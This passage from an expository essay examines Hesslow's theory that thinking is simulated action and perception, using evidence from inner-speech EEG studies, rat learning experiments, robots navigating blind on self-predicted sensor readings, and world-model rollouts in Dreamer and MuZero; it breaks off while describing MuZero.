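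Ma and Tian (2019), in *Distinct Mechanisms of Imagery Differentially Influence Speech Perception*, cite further evidence for two routes, one from movement and one from memory. Imagined speaking and imagined hearing changed the brain's response to real sounds in opposite directions. But Fernyhough reports that imagined speaking increased the response in that research, whereas it reduced the N1 in the Whitford experiments. Timing may explain the conflict, because Whitford's participants imagined the syllable exactly when the real one began.

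### Why self-caused sensations are weaker

Speaking dampens the auditory cortex's response. People's responses to their own touch are also weaker, which helps explain why they can't tickle themselves. A weaker response may seem odd as evidence of simulated perception, because if preparing to speak activates the auditory cortex, speaking should not dampen its response.

Hesslow replies that the dampened response comes after the movement is complete, so a simulated perception could still have occurred earlier. This is logically possible, but the dampening can begin sooner than he assumes. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* cites experiments in which sounds played while people were preparing to speak also produced weaker responses. In the Whitford experiments, the response was weaker even though nobody moved.

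A better reply is that dampening depends on anticipation. Suppose the brain responds mainly to the part of a sound that it did not predict:

response = response to the sound alone − predicted part

Suppose a syllable heard without preparation produces a response of 10 units, and preparing to say a syllable predicts 4 of them. A matching sound then produces 6 units, while a completely different sound still produces 10. Speaking aloud gives a similar pattern. *Error-dependent modulation of speech-induced auditory suppression for pitch-shifted voice feedback* reports that the response was dampened most when 22 people heard their normal voices, and less or not at all when the researchers shifted the pitch.

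The same prediction might produce the inner voice. *Corollary Discharge Provides the Sensory Content of Inner Speech* tests the theory that what people hear in inner speech is the predicted sound of their own voice, which normally filters out the real sound. Silent speech makes no sound to filter, so only the prediction would remain. This is very close to Hesslow's account of a silent conversation.

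However, a signal could reduce the response to "ba" just by making the auditory cortex less sensitive to that syllable, without being anything like hearing it. Tian and Poeppel's recordings are better evidence of simulated perception, because the activity over the temporal lobes resembled a response to sound when there was no sound.

The prediction may not always come from a motor command either. Seidel and Bellebaum (2025) studied sounds that people triggered by moving their eyes, and note in *Conflicting Motor Plans and Sensory Attenuation* that more general kinds of prediction may contribute to dampening. When Whitford and colleagues had 30 people say the syllables softly aloud, the N1 was again smaller for matching syllables than for different ones but, puzzlingly, it was smallest when people only listened. The researchers suggest that hearing a stranger's loud voice instead of their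 own violated the speakers' predictions even when the syllable matched.

Problems with this kind of prediction might cause some people to mistake their inner speech for someone else's voice. *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech* (Whitford, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that when the inner and heard syllables matched, the N1 was smaller in 43 healthy people, as usual, but larger in 55 patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders who were currently hearing voices. If the voices are misidentified inner speech, these patients still simulate sounds even though the dampening has gone wrong. Dampening would then be a poor measure of whether someone has simulated a perception.

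### Planning several moves

The experiments so far have concerned single steps. Hesslow thinks people solve the Tower of London puzzle by a chain of such steps. The puzzle has three coloured balls and three pouches, which can hold one, two and three balls. The player must turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible, moving one ball at a time.

Suppose the red ball is in the smallest pouch and the blue ball lies on top of the green one in the largest. The goal is to have blue in the smallest pouch, red in the middle one and green in the largest. Preparing to move red to the middle pouch calls up the sight of an empty small pouch. This prompts the player to covertly move blue there, which calls up the finished arrangement. Starting with blue in the middle pouch would take four moves instead of two, and the player can discover this without touching a ball.

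Brain scans of people solving the puzzle show activity in the premotor and supplementary motor areas and in the parietal and occipital lobes. The cerebellum and the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, are also active, as Hesslow would expect. People with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, perform worse or differently on the puzzle.

The scans fit his account but are too slow to show whether each covert move came before the sight of its result. Players also look back and forth between the two arrangements, which would activate visual areas and areas that control eye movements even if they simulated nothing.

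### The rats that avoided the dark box

In 1949 Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman let rats explore a T-shaped maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right. Both boxes contained food. The researchers then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber that resembled the left box. Back in the maze, the rats went to the light box, although nobody had punished them for turning left.

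Hesslow suggests that when a rat begins to turn left, simulated fear of the dark box stops it, much as simulated fear stops the cook from reaching for the hot pan. Preparing to turn right calls up the light box, so nothing stops the rat from going there.

Tolman thought that animals form a cognitive map, an inner picture of how places are laid out. A rat with such a map could work out that turning left leads to a place like the one where it received shocks. Hesslow doubts that even people usually navigate with such maps. He cites student nurses who found their way around a complex hospital but had no overall map of it after two years. People can also learn a route in one direction without being able to follow it back. A map should show the route both ways, whereas links between actions and their results work only in the direction they were learned.

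The T-maze experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the rats had already walked down both arms. A shortcut would be a better test. Suppose a rat has learned to reach food by walking 3 metres east and then 4 metres north. With an accurate map, it could work out the direct route of 5 metres. If it relied on Hesslow's chain, it could find only the route it had learned, because it has never learned what follows from walking diagonally.

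Reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from rewards, describes the choice in numbers. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action and updates it after taking that action:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose each box was worth 1 during exploration, so both turns have a value of 1. The shocks don't change either value, because the rat made no turns while it received them. A model-free rat should therefore still go left about half the time.

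A *model-based* learner also learns where each action leads. It calculates an action's value from the present worth of its possible results:

value of action = sum of (probability of each result × worth of that result)

If the shocks lower the value of a dark box to −4, turning left has a value of −4 and turning right still has a value of 1, so the rat goes right. Hesslow's explanation is similar, with anticipation serving as the model and learned emotion as the value.

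The two accounts could still predict different choices if both boxes were safe but one held more food. A model-based learner that compares all its options should reliably pick the box with more food. Hesslow's rat considers one turn at a time and might make the first turn that calls up something pleasant, so its choice could depend on which turn it prepared first.

The rats may also have simulated nothing at the junction. Peter Dayan proposed a method in 1993 in which a learner stores how often each choice eventually leads to each place, then multiplies these numbers by the places' current value. A rat that learned this way would avoid the left arm as soon as dark boxes became frightening, without calling up the sight of one.

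Recordings suggest that rats sometimes look ahead. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded neurons in the hippocampus that normally fire when a rat is in particular places. When rats paused at a junction, neurons for places further along one arm fired in sequence, then those for the other arm. This looks like a simulated walk, but it could also reflect the use of a cognitive map, which many researchers expect to find in the hippocampus. To support Hesslow's account in particular, recordings would have to show that preparing a turn starts the sequence and that activity in sensory areas follows.

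### Avoiding a food that causes sickness

A map of places can't explain how rats choose between two actions in the same place. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. They then made one food less valuable to the rats by pairing it with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. When the rats could press and pull again, they avoided the action that had earned that food, although the action had never made them sick.

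On Hesslow's account, preparing to press the lever calls up a perception of the food, which has become unpleasant, so the rat stops. A model-based learner would also stop, because the food's lower value makes pressing the lever less valuable. Anthony Dickinson and others conclude that rats have genuine goals and beliefs about what their actions cause. The experiment doesn't show which description is right, but it is better evidence than the maze for a link from actions to results, because a rat in the maze could have learned only that one place leads to another.

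Habits are harder for Hesslow to explain. In 1982 Christopher Adams found that rats with much more practice at pressing a lever kept pressing it after he devalued the food. If practice strengthens the link between pressing and food, these rats should have been more sensitive to the change. Many reinforcement learning theorists say practice shifts control from a model-based system to a model-free one. Hesslow could say that a practised press happens too quickly for the simulated food to stop it. In that case, making the rats wait before they press should restore their sensitivity.

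### Interrupting the covert action

A decisive test would interrupt a covert action and check whether the expected perception still appears. Suppose a volunteer has electrodes in both the auditory cortex and the frontal areas that prepare speech. They imagine saying "ba", and a program recognises the syllable from activity in the auditory cortex. On other trials, an electrical pulse disrupts the frontal areas just as the volunteer begins to prepare the syllable. Hesslow's theory predicts that the "ba" pattern will then be missing from the auditory cortex. If Bach and colleagues are right that the imagined sound normally comes first, the pattern should still appear.

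The experiment would need three controls. The same pulse should leave the pattern intact when the volunteer hears a real "ba", because otherwise it may have disrupted hearing. It should also leave the pattern intact when the volunteer recalls a sound from memory without covert speech, because otherwise it may have disrupted imagination in general. A pulse that arrives after the imagined syllable is over should not affect the pattern.

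Researchers could run a similar test on rats that have learned to press a lever for food. They would silence the neurons that prepare the press, while checking that the rats could still taste and recognise the food. If activity representing the food normally appeared before a press but disappeared when these neurons were silenced, the covert press must have helped to call it up. If the activity still appeared, the rats would be anticipating the food in some other way.

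## Robots that steer by predicted sensations

It is hard to tell which of a brain's connections are needed for thinking, because they are all present at once. A robot has only the connections its builders give it, so if it can steer by predicted sensations without its sensors, the connections that produce those predictions are enough for that task, at least in a robot.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues suggested how to build such a machine from artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by adjustable connections called weights. One network would turn sensory input into an action, and another would predict how the action changes the input. If the predictions replaced the real input, the two networks could keep running without the outside world. In Hesslow's notation, the first network produces r1 from s1, and the second predicts s2 from r1.

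Hesslow and his colleagues based their test on an experiment by Lee and Thompson, who let people look around a room, then asked them to close their eyes and walk to marks on the floor, avoid obstacles and throw things at targets. People did almost as well as with their eyes open. The equivalent for a robot is a blind run, in which predicted sensations replace its sensor readings while it acts. The robot's wheels really turn, so a blind run tests simulated perception and anticipation but involves no covert action.

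### Short sensors and missed turns

The first experiments used a computer simulation of the Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot about 55 mm across. Jirenhed and colleagues placed it in corridors shaped like an "h" or a "T". Its eight infrared sensors measured how close the walls were, but only within about one robot width.

The researchers evolved the robot's networks instead of programming them. Each generation contained 150 networks with different weights, and the 30 with the best scores passed their weights to the next generation with random changes. At first the score rewarded only driving fast and straight without hitting anything. Networks that could do this appeared in fewer than 100 generations.

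In the second experiment, the networks also had to predict the next reading of every sensor. The researchers selected the 60 best drivers in each generation and then the 30 best predictors among them. The networks were recurrent: they fed some of their own activity back to themselves, which gave them a short memory. They produced the motor command and the prediction in parallel, so the prediction didn't use the motor command as an input, although Hesslow's third assumption is about the link from one to the other.

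For the blind runs, the researchers took the 20 best predictors from each environment. Each robot first drove for 200 or 250 steps with its sensors on. It then drove 10 steps blind and 40 with its sensors on, and repeated this cycle five times. The two robots the researchers describe in detail hit a wall only once, but they came close to the walls and mostly failed to start their turns in time.

One of these robots steered by keeping a wall on its right. It constantly predicted full activation for one right-hand sensor, which was nearly always correct. It completely failed to predict the activity of three sensors on its left and front, which were seldom active but helped it decide when to turn.

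Ziemke and colleagues later attributed the failure to the sensors' short range. A front sensor became active so rarely that predicting its activity brought little evolutionary benefit, and the networks evolved to predict that its reading would stay the same. If a front sensor switches on once and off once in 50 steps, this prediction is wrong at only 2 steps, an accuracy of 96%, but one of those steps is where the robot needs to turn. In a blind run the error also persists, because the network receives its prediction of "off" as its next input and predicts "off" again.

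Jirenhed and colleagues regarded the result as evidence neither for nor against the simulation hypothesis. They pointed out that Lee and Thompson's subjects had seen the whole room, whereas the robot could detect a wall only when it was almost touching it. They also suspected that three hidden units, the units between a network's input and output, were too few. But the failure shows that a network can predict well on average and still be useless for simulation, because the rare changes are the most important ones to predict.

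### Four corridors and a new reward

In their next experiments, published in 2005, Ziemke and colleagues gave the simulated Khepera a longer-range sensor for detecting landmarks. This "rod sensor" covered an angle of about 30 degrees, had a range of about 30 cm and supplied ten readings. The robot drove around a square of four equally long corridors, with a rod standing just outside the end of each. The walls were too low for the sensor to detect, so the robot had to avoid them using the rods alone. The sensor's readings changed gradually as the robot approached a rod, which gave a network something to predict for much of the way.

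The researchers tried several kinds of network and got the best results from two separate feed-forward modules, whose output depends only on their present input. The *sensorimotor module* turned the ten readings into speeds for the left and right wheels. The *prediction module* took the ten readings and the two speeds and predicted the next ten readings. This design is much closer to Hesslow's chain than the 2001 network was, because the action is one of the inputs to the prediction: (s1, r1) → s2.

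Evolution set the weights of the sensorimotor module first, with the sensors on. At every step, the robot earned a score of

f = vl + vr − |vl − vr|

Here vl and vr are the speeds of the left and right wheels. A speed of 1 means full speed forward, 0.5 means standing still, and 0 means full speed backward. The first two terms reward speed, and the last subtracts the difference between the wheels, which makes turning costly:

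| Movement | vl | vr | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at full speed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gentle right turn | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Standing still | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Spinning on the spot | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The formula gives twice the speed of the slower wheel, so a robot scores most per step by driving straight. But in a corridor, a robot that never turns soon crashes, which ends its run. Twenty steps at full speed before a crash earn at most 40 points, while a hundred steps with some gentle turns can earn well over 150.

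Once the sensorimotor module worked, the researchers evolved the prediction module by making the robot drive blind and scoring it with the same formula. They no longer rewarded accurate predictions, as they had in 2001, but only output that kept the robot moving quickly around the square. They expected this scoring to limit what the module could produce, because the sensorimotor module had learned its responses from real readings. They also tried evolving both modules together, which they had thought would work better, but got no good results.

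### A blind lap

The best-documented robot drove one lap with its sensors on and a second lap blind. The blind lap lasted more than 100 steps, included four well-timed turns, and followed almost the same path as the first. In some cases a robot drove blind for hundreds of steps.

Many other blind runs ended in a collision. In one, the robot made its first turn too early and at the wrong angle. The researchers ran this second lap in an empty space, without walls to stop the robot, and it went on to trace the shape of the corridors quite accurately. They admit that their scoring could easily have discarded such a network over a single mistake, whereas a blindfolded person who touches a wall can correct their course.

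Success also depended on how the robot drove. Some sensorimotor modules steered straight at a rod and then turned sharply. These modules worked well with the sensors on, but the researchers never found a prediction module that could produce the readings the modules needed for a blind run.

The blind robot steered by readings it generated for itself and drove almost exactly as it did with its sensors on. But none of the prediction modules the researchers evolved produced readings that resembled the real ones.

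### Predictions that count steps

To find out why, Ziemke and colleagues examined the five hidden units of the sensorimotor module. With the sensors on, a unit called h2 mostly controlled the turns. It drove the right wheel forward while a rod was in view. At the end of a corridor, the robot had turned so far that the rod was out of view. This switched h2 off, the right wheel slowed, and the robot turned right for five steps.

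A blind robot without memory cannot reproduce these readings. During a turn no rod is in view for several steps, so all ten readings stay at the same low level until the next rod appears. Suppose one reading goes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3. A feed-forward network always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't predict 0 three times and then 0.3. If it predicts 0 after the first 0, it will predict 0 for ever, and if it predicts 0.3, the rod will appear too soon.

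A sequence such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 avoids the problem because every value is different and can lead to its own next value. A solution of this kind evolved. Four of the ten self-generated readings changed continuously where the real ones would have stayed level and then jumped, so those four tracked how many steps the robot had taken.

The hidden units also changed roles, although the two laps looked alike from outside. In the blind lap, h2 stayed fully active and had no effect on the turns. Units h1 and h3 started each turn by slowing the right wheel, and the turn took four steps instead of five.

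### Is this simulated perception?

Ziemke and colleagues raise this question and leave it open. They concede that the self-generated readings may be too different from real ones to count as a simulation in a narrow sense. But people who find their way with their eyes closed don't need activity in their eyes either. The robot's equivalent of a perception might therefore lie in the hidden units, where the activity of h1 and h3 was roughly similar in the two laps. The researchers are unsure whether it makes sense to call that activity a perception.

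Hesslow says that simulated perception resembles ordinary perception and that it prompts the same behaviour. The robot's simulated readings prompted the same behaviour as real ones but did not resemble them. In 2010 Gigliotta and colleagues argued that a robot's simulation should be judged by whether it supports successful behaviour, not by whether it resembles ordinary perception.

That standard is too easy to meet when a robot has only one thing to do. A timer that started a right turn at regular intervals could also guide the Khepera around the square, without simulating the sight of a rod. In Hesslow's theory, a simulated perception is useful because it can prompt whatever the real one would, including responses that the thinker has never made in that order, but the Khepera had no opportunity to do this.

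The experiment is also weaker evidence for anticipation than it first appears. The sensorimotor module always answers the same readings with the same wheel speeds:

r1 = respond(s1)

s2 = predict(s1, r1)

The wheel speeds therefore give the prediction module no information that the readings don't already contain, so it could guide the robot around a lap without using them. To show that the action called up the perception, the researchers would have had to change the action, for example by making the robot go straight on at a corner, and check that the prediction changed to match, but they report no such test.

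### Memory or simulation?

Later work at the University of Skövde suggests that the strange readings were avoidable. In *Representation as Internal Simulation*, Svensson, Morse and Ziemke (2009) used a simulated e-puck robot in a similar square of corridors. It had only short-range sensors, like the robots that failed in 2001.

Their controller contained an echo state network, a pool of 150 units with random connections that never change. Activity from each input circulates in the pool and gradually fades. If 80% of it survived each step, for instance, about 1% would be left after 20 steps. Training changes only the connections that lead from the pool to the predictions. It adjusts them after every step in proportion to the error:

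weight change = learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (real reading − p) × activity

Here, p is the predicted reading and "activity" is the activity of the unit at the other end of the connection. The adjustment is zero when the prediction is exactly right.

This robot could also drive blind, and its predictions did resemble the real readings. One lap took about 200 steps, and the predictions stayed fairly accurate for roughly 800 steps. After that, the network still predicted walls at the corners, but its timing became increasingly inaccurate.

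Svensson and colleagues suggest that the fading memory explains the resemblance. The memory lasted about 20 steps, longer than the robot ever went without detecting a corner wall, so the network didn't have to turn its inputs into a counter. This is plausible, but they had also gone back to rewarding accurate predictions, which could explain the resemblance just as well, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

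If the 2005 robot's readings served as a memory, perhaps it needed only a memory. In 2004 van Dartel, Postma and van den Herik tested this possibility in a different task, in *Categorisation through internal simulation of perception and behaviour*. Their simulated robots moved along the bottom of a grid while objects fell towards them at a slant. A robot had to catch small objects, two cells wide, and avoid large ones, four cells wide. The researchers cut off its sensors in the last steps of a fall.

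Some robots could feed extra outputs back into their inputs to stand in for the missing readings, and others could not. The feedback gave a small advantage to robots with feed-forward networks but no general advantage to robots with recurrent networks, which already had a memory. Van Dartel and colleagues concluded that the simulation hypothesis "may be too specific", since any kind of feedback inside the network seemed to be enough.

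Their result makes it harder to claim that the blind Khepera needed to simulate anything, but it is less of a problem for Hesslow's account of thinking, because the task required so little thought. Every object moved two columns sideways at each step, so a robot that had identified a small object only had to keep moving at the same rate. The researchers also do not report whether the fed-back outputs resembled sensor readings.

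A planning task should show more clearly what simulation adds to memory, so van Dartel and Postma, in *Symbol manipulation by internal simulation of perception and behaviour*, gave simulated robots the 12 standard Tower of London problems. All the robots had recurrent networks, but only some could try out moves internally and receive the resulting "expected state" as input. With 14 hidden units, both kinds solved at least 95% of the problems. The robots with expected states used significantly fewer moves, and their move counts were closer to people's.

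The expected states cast doubt on whether this is the benefit that Hesslow would predict. Most of them either matched the current arrangement of the balls or never occurred. In one problem, the network generated the goal arrangement eight times before it made the final move. Van Dartel and Postma think these repetitions built up enough activation to trigger the move, which is different from looking ahead. The model also had a built-in step that worked out where each internal move would lead, so the network didn't have to learn anticipation. Van Dartel and Postma's conclusion that infants may solve such tasks by internal simulation goes far beyond this evidence.

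### Looking for a way through while standing still

A robot can also simulate a movement without making it, which allows researchers to test covert action. In *Perception through Visuomotor Anticipation in a Mobile Robot*, Hoffmann did this with a real four-wheeled robot whose camera captured its whole surroundings. Standing among bricks wrapped in red paper, the robot took a single picture and predicted how the picture would change if the robot moved.

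The robot collected training data by driving around at random for more than 9,000 two-second intervals. Hoffmann reduced each picture to 40 × 40 grey pixels and trained a separate small network to predict each pixel. Each network's inputs were the two wheel speeds and an 11 × 11 square of pixels around the pixel it predicted.

Each predicted picture contained some noise and became the input for the next prediction, so the noise built up and ruined the picture after a few steps. Hoffmann solved this with a program that divided the picture into 100 patches after every step and altered each one to fit the kinds of patch that had occurred in training. This kept the simulated pictures looking like pictures of bricks. The 2005 Khepera had no similar way to keep its predictions close to real readings.

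The robot could judge how far away a brick was by simulating a drive towards it, with distance measured as the number of steps before a collision. At 50 mm per second, a two-second step covers 10 cm, so a brick 30 cm farther away should take about three more steps to reach. The number of simulated steps did increase at about this rate.

The robot could also tell a dead end from a passage by simulating an attempt to drive through. Hoffmann trained the whole system six times and tested it on 16 arrangements of bricks. Four of the six versions classified every arrangement correctly, and the other two together mistook five passages for dead ends. In one case, noise produced a nonexistent brick that blocked the simulated path.

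Hoffmann wrote the rules that chose each simulated move from the predicted picture, such as turning left when the nearest brick was on the right. Choosing moves this way works like Hesslow's chain. Hoffmann also had the robot simulate combinations of left and right turns until it found an exit. This took about 8,000 predictions for the 16 arrangements, compared with 265 with the rules, and he considers it biologically implausible.

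*Detecting Affordances by Visuomotor Simulation* (Schenck, Hasenbein and Möller, 2016) compared guided and unguided simulation more systematically. It also used a real robot, but this one learned which move to make. The robot first learned to predict the effects of its movements, then simulated short sequences of moves to find which first move led to the smoothest path without a collision. These results trained the part of the controller that chose the moves. The robot thus acquired some of its responses from simulated experience, as Hesslow thinks animals do.

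The researchers tested the robot with 40 passages and 20 dead ends. They compared its learned choices with a random walk, in which chance decided each simulated move. The table gives the best version of each:

| | Learned choices | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Passages recognised | 91.3% | 76.5% |
| Dead ends recognised | 100% | 95.5% |
| Average attempts needed to find a way through | About 2.5 | 8.6 |
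| Average predictions per test | 686 | 3,698 |

The random walk did surprisingly well, so accurate prediction alone can solve much of this problem if a robot has time for many attempts. The learned responses made the simulation far more efficient, so the link from perception to action also matters.

Hoffmann says nobody knows whether brains recognise things this way. He notes that people can tell whether a picture contains an animal in about 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for a chain of simulated steps. Simulation might still help people learn to recognise things that they later recognise at a glance.

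### New routes through an apartment

People can imagine going from their bed to the street by a route they have never taken. Hesslow would explain this by saying that they combine links from other journeys. The 2005 Khepera robot could not have shown this ability because it only drove around one square.

*Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* (2016) reports a test with a simulated robot in a simulated apartment. The robot's laser scanner measured distances across 270 degrees, and the researchers summarised these distances as 20 numbers. They steered the robot along three routes, four times each: from the storage room to the kitchen, from the bed to the television, and from the bathroom to the elevator.

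The robot's controller stored the sequences of events it had encountered as rules that predicted the next event from earlier ones. Each event combined a sensor reading with a motor command. If one event could lead to several others, the controller added a longer rule that took earlier events into account. A goal signal gave the rules from one demonstrated route a weight of 1 and those from the other two a weight of 0.1. The robot could therefore start on one route and switch to another where the two looked alike. Going from the bed to the kitchen, it first relied on the route to the television, then switched after about 10 seconds to the one that ended in the kitchen.

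The researchers combined each of the three starting points with each of the three goals, so six of the nine journeys were new. The robot made every journey 20 times by driving and 20 times covertly. In the covert runs, only the first sensor reading was real. After that, the controller predicted each event from the ones before it while the robot stood still.

| Outcome | Driving | Covert runs |
|---|---|---|
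| Reached the correct goal | 65% | 75% |
| Reached another goal | 29% | 7% |
| Reached no goal | 6% | 18% |

The researchers think the higher success rate of the covert runs might help explain why mental practice benefits athletes. The higher rate also suggests that the simulations were too optimistic. If a robot uses a covert run to decide whether a journey will work, the run should fail when the real journey would fail. Bach and colleagues noticed the same optimism in people's imagined movements.

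The researchers had also expected a covert run to take as long as the real journey, since people take about as long to imagine a walk as to make it, but the durations differed significantly. A typical covert run from the storage room to the television took 30 seconds, while a real one took 18. Many stored rules fitted the readings in the storage room, and the predictions probably switched between them, so the simulated robot took 17.5 seconds to leave the room, compared with 4 seconds for the real one.

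A covert run from the bed to the elevator lasted 18 seconds instead of 29. The readings at a doorway resembled those in front of the elevator, so the simulation jumped from the doorway to the elevator and skipped the corridor in between. A driving robot does not skip the corridor, because its next reading comes from wherever it is.

Even the successful covert runs moved in steps of a twentieth of a second, so they don't model a thought like "going to Paris", which skips nearly everything on the way. In 2005 Stening and colleagues made some progress towards this with a two-level controller. Its lower level learned to sort readings into simple categories such as "corner" and "corridor", and its upper level used these categories to simulate the rough layout of the environment. The categories still followed the order in which the robot met them, so a direct link from an abstract action to a distant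 sight has yet to be built.

Most of these robots learned to predict from actual sensor readings. In 2013 Svensson and colleagues explored the idea that dream-like activity could help a robot develop its simulations. A robot that generated its own sequences while inactive could practise combinations it seldom or never meets. The apartment robot shows how this might go wrong. If it learned from its covert runs, each repetition would strengthen the jump from the doorway to the elevator, with no readings from the real corridor to correct it. A robot that learned this way would need regular experience of its surroundings, or some way to keep the sequences it generates from overriding what it has observed.

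### What an imagining machine needs

These robots do such different things that it is unclear which, if any, can imagine. In *Architectures for functional imagination*, Marques and Holland (2009) use the term "functional imagination" for a mechanism that lets an agent with a body simulate its own actions and their sensory consequences, and behave better as a result. They set out five requirements for such a mechanism. In a related paper, *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, Marques, Holland and Newcombe identify five components and claim that they may be sufficient as well as necessary.

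According to Schenck and colleagues, the system must be able to hold covert motor states and sensory states that it has generated itself, and to predict future sensory states. It also needs goals, a way of evaluating sensory states, and a way of selecting actions.

Hesslow's three assumptions cover the first part of this list. He attributes evaluation to learned emotion and selection to the responses that each perception prompts, but his chain has no separate place for goals. The apartment robot suggests why it might need one. The robot's readings at the bedside were the same whether the researchers wanted it to go to the kitchen or the television, so the readings alone could not determine where it should turn. In Hesslow's terms, the goal signal might be a sustained covert action, such as "going to the kitchen", that influences every smaller action it involves.

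By these requirements, the 2005 Khepera didn't imagine, because it carried out all its actions, had no goal that could vary, and could not judge one simulated outcome better than another. Hoffmann's robot did hold back its movements, but it relied entirely on rules that Hoffmann had written to judge whether the path ahead was blocked. The apartment robot had a goal but could not evaluate the result, and the researchers inspected plots of the covert runs to see where each had ended. Shanahan's *Consciousness, Emotion, and Imagination* describes a controller for a simulated robot that comes closer to Hesslow's account of evaluation, because emotion helps to select both real and simulated actions.

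The requirements don't cover what starts the simulation. Grush assigns this role to an executive process, but Hesslow does not. The Khepera, Hoffmann's robot and the apartment robot don't help settle this disagreement, because the researchers decided when each simulation began. A better test would be a robot that holds back its movement when the outcome is uncertain, simulates what would follow, and then acts or stays where it is.

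### From robots to brains

The e-puck's predictions stayed accurate for about 800 steps, and the apartment robot covertly reached places by routes it had never taken. These results answer a serious doubt about the simulation hypothesis, that errors would accumulate and make the chain useless after a few steps because each simulated perception depends on the one before it. Errors did accumulate this way in Hoffmann's robot until he added a way to clean up the pictures. Neither the e-puck nor the apartment robot had a map of its surroundings or an inner agent that watched the simulation, so learned links between sensations and actions are enough for some simple kinds of looking ahead.

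These links are sufficient only in very simple surroundings, such as four identical corridors or a few red bricks on a floor. Even the apartment robot reduced everything around it to 20 distances. The experiments can't show whether the same links would support a conversation or a plan for next year. They also leave open the separate question of whether a robot that simulates perceptions has an inner world in the sense that people do.

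These robots also don't show that brains work in the same way. The 2005 Khepera made the same turns by two different methods, depending on whether its sensors were on. Van Dartel's robots coped with missing input equally well whether they fed back their outputs or simply had a memory. Since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a robot that behaves like a person is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism. The researchers also chose the sensors, network sizes and training method partly because other choices had failed, and brains need not match those choices.

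A robot's mistakes can be more informative than its successes, because different mechanisms tend to fail differently. The apartment robot's covert runs were too long where many continuations fitted the readings, and too short where two places looked alike. *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* suggests looking for the same distortions in people. Volunteers could learn a route through a building with two identical doorways, then imagine walking it and press a button at each landmark. If they imagine the route as a chain of associated perceptions, they should sometimes jump from the first doorway to what lies beyond the second, skipping the landmarks in between. People who follow the route on an inner map should be less likely to make that mistake.

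## Whether rollouts in current planning systems implement the hypothesis

Engineers now train networks to predict much richer input than the apartment robot's 20 distances, such as what a camera or game screen will show next. They use these networks to guide agents that play computer games or move robot arms. They call such a network a *world model* because it predicts how a situation will change, usually in response to actions.

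World models for planning usually compress the pixels an agent sees into a *latent state*, a long list of numbers describing the situation. They then predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Repeating this for a series of actions produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states. Many agents also have a *policy*, which maps the current state to an action.

A rollout looks very much like the covert part of Hesslow's chain:

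state 1 → action 1 → state 2 → action 2 → state 3 → …

The resemblance may be superficial, because the arrows do not show where the actions come from, when the rollout happens, or whether the states are anything like perceptions. Dreamer, MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC differ on all three points.

### Practising in imagined situations

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn by trial and error inside their own world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, described the third version, and *Nature* published the work in 2025 under a slightly different title. When this agent acts in a real environment (or a real game), it repeats three calculations:

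memory = sequence model(previous memory, previous code, previous action)

code = encoder(memory, picture)

action = policy(memory, code)

The code is a compressed description of the current picture, and the memory carries information forward from earlier steps. Together they form the latent state. To imagine, Dreamer leaves out the picture and changes only the second line:

code = predictor(memory)

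The policy responds to the predicted code just as it would to a real one. Its action goes into the sequence model, which updates the memory, and the cycle repeats for 16 steps.

In the game Minecraft, 36,000 steps take 30 minutes, so 16 steps cover only 0.8 seconds. A further network, the critic, estimates the rewards that will follow. Dreamer combines these estimates with the rewards it predicts during the rollout, working backwards from the last step:

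return = reward + 0.997 × [(1 − λ) × critic's estimate + λ × return from the next step]

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rollout counts compared with the critic. At the last step, the return is just the critic's estimate.

Suppose a rollout has three states, which the critic values at 5, 4 and 8, and the first two bring rewards of 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, and rounding the 0.997 to 1, the return is 8 for the last state, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 for the middle one and 0 + 2.5 + 3.5 = 6 for the first. Since 6 is higher than the critic's estimate of 5, training makes the policy more likely to take the same action in that first state.

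Hafner and colleagues tested the agent on finding diamonds in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and involves collecting or making 12 items in order. Every agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of play, without any examples from human players. But the agent chooses its actions in the game "without lookahead planning", using what its policy has already learned. Its rollouts start from situations stored in its records and serve only to train it.

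Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained the next version, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned first to predict the video and then to imitate the players, and finally practised inside its own predictions. It first played the real game when the researchers tested it, and it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour games, or about seven.

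That is a low success rate, but practising in the world model also helped the agent reach easier goals more often and sooner than imitation alone did. This is good evidence that an artificial agent can get better at acting by rehearsing actions it doesn't carry out.

Dreamer 4's designers also had to avoid a problem seen in the apartment robot, whose covert runs succeeded more often than its real journeys. They trained the policy partly on recordings chosen for the players' success, but they didn't select recordings this way when training the model to predict, to avoid overly optimistic rollouts. They also let the agent's current task influence its predictions only through its actions. Otherwise the model might learn that an agent looking for diamonds tends to find them, whatever it does.

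The older version persists. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn from latent rollouts.

### Searching before each move

MuZero, which DeepMind researchers developed for board games and Atari video games, simulates possible moves when it has to choose one. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, first described it, and *Nature* published the paper in 2020. It combines three learned functions:

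state = representation(recent observations)

next state, reward = dynamics(state, action)

move probabilities, value = prediction(state)

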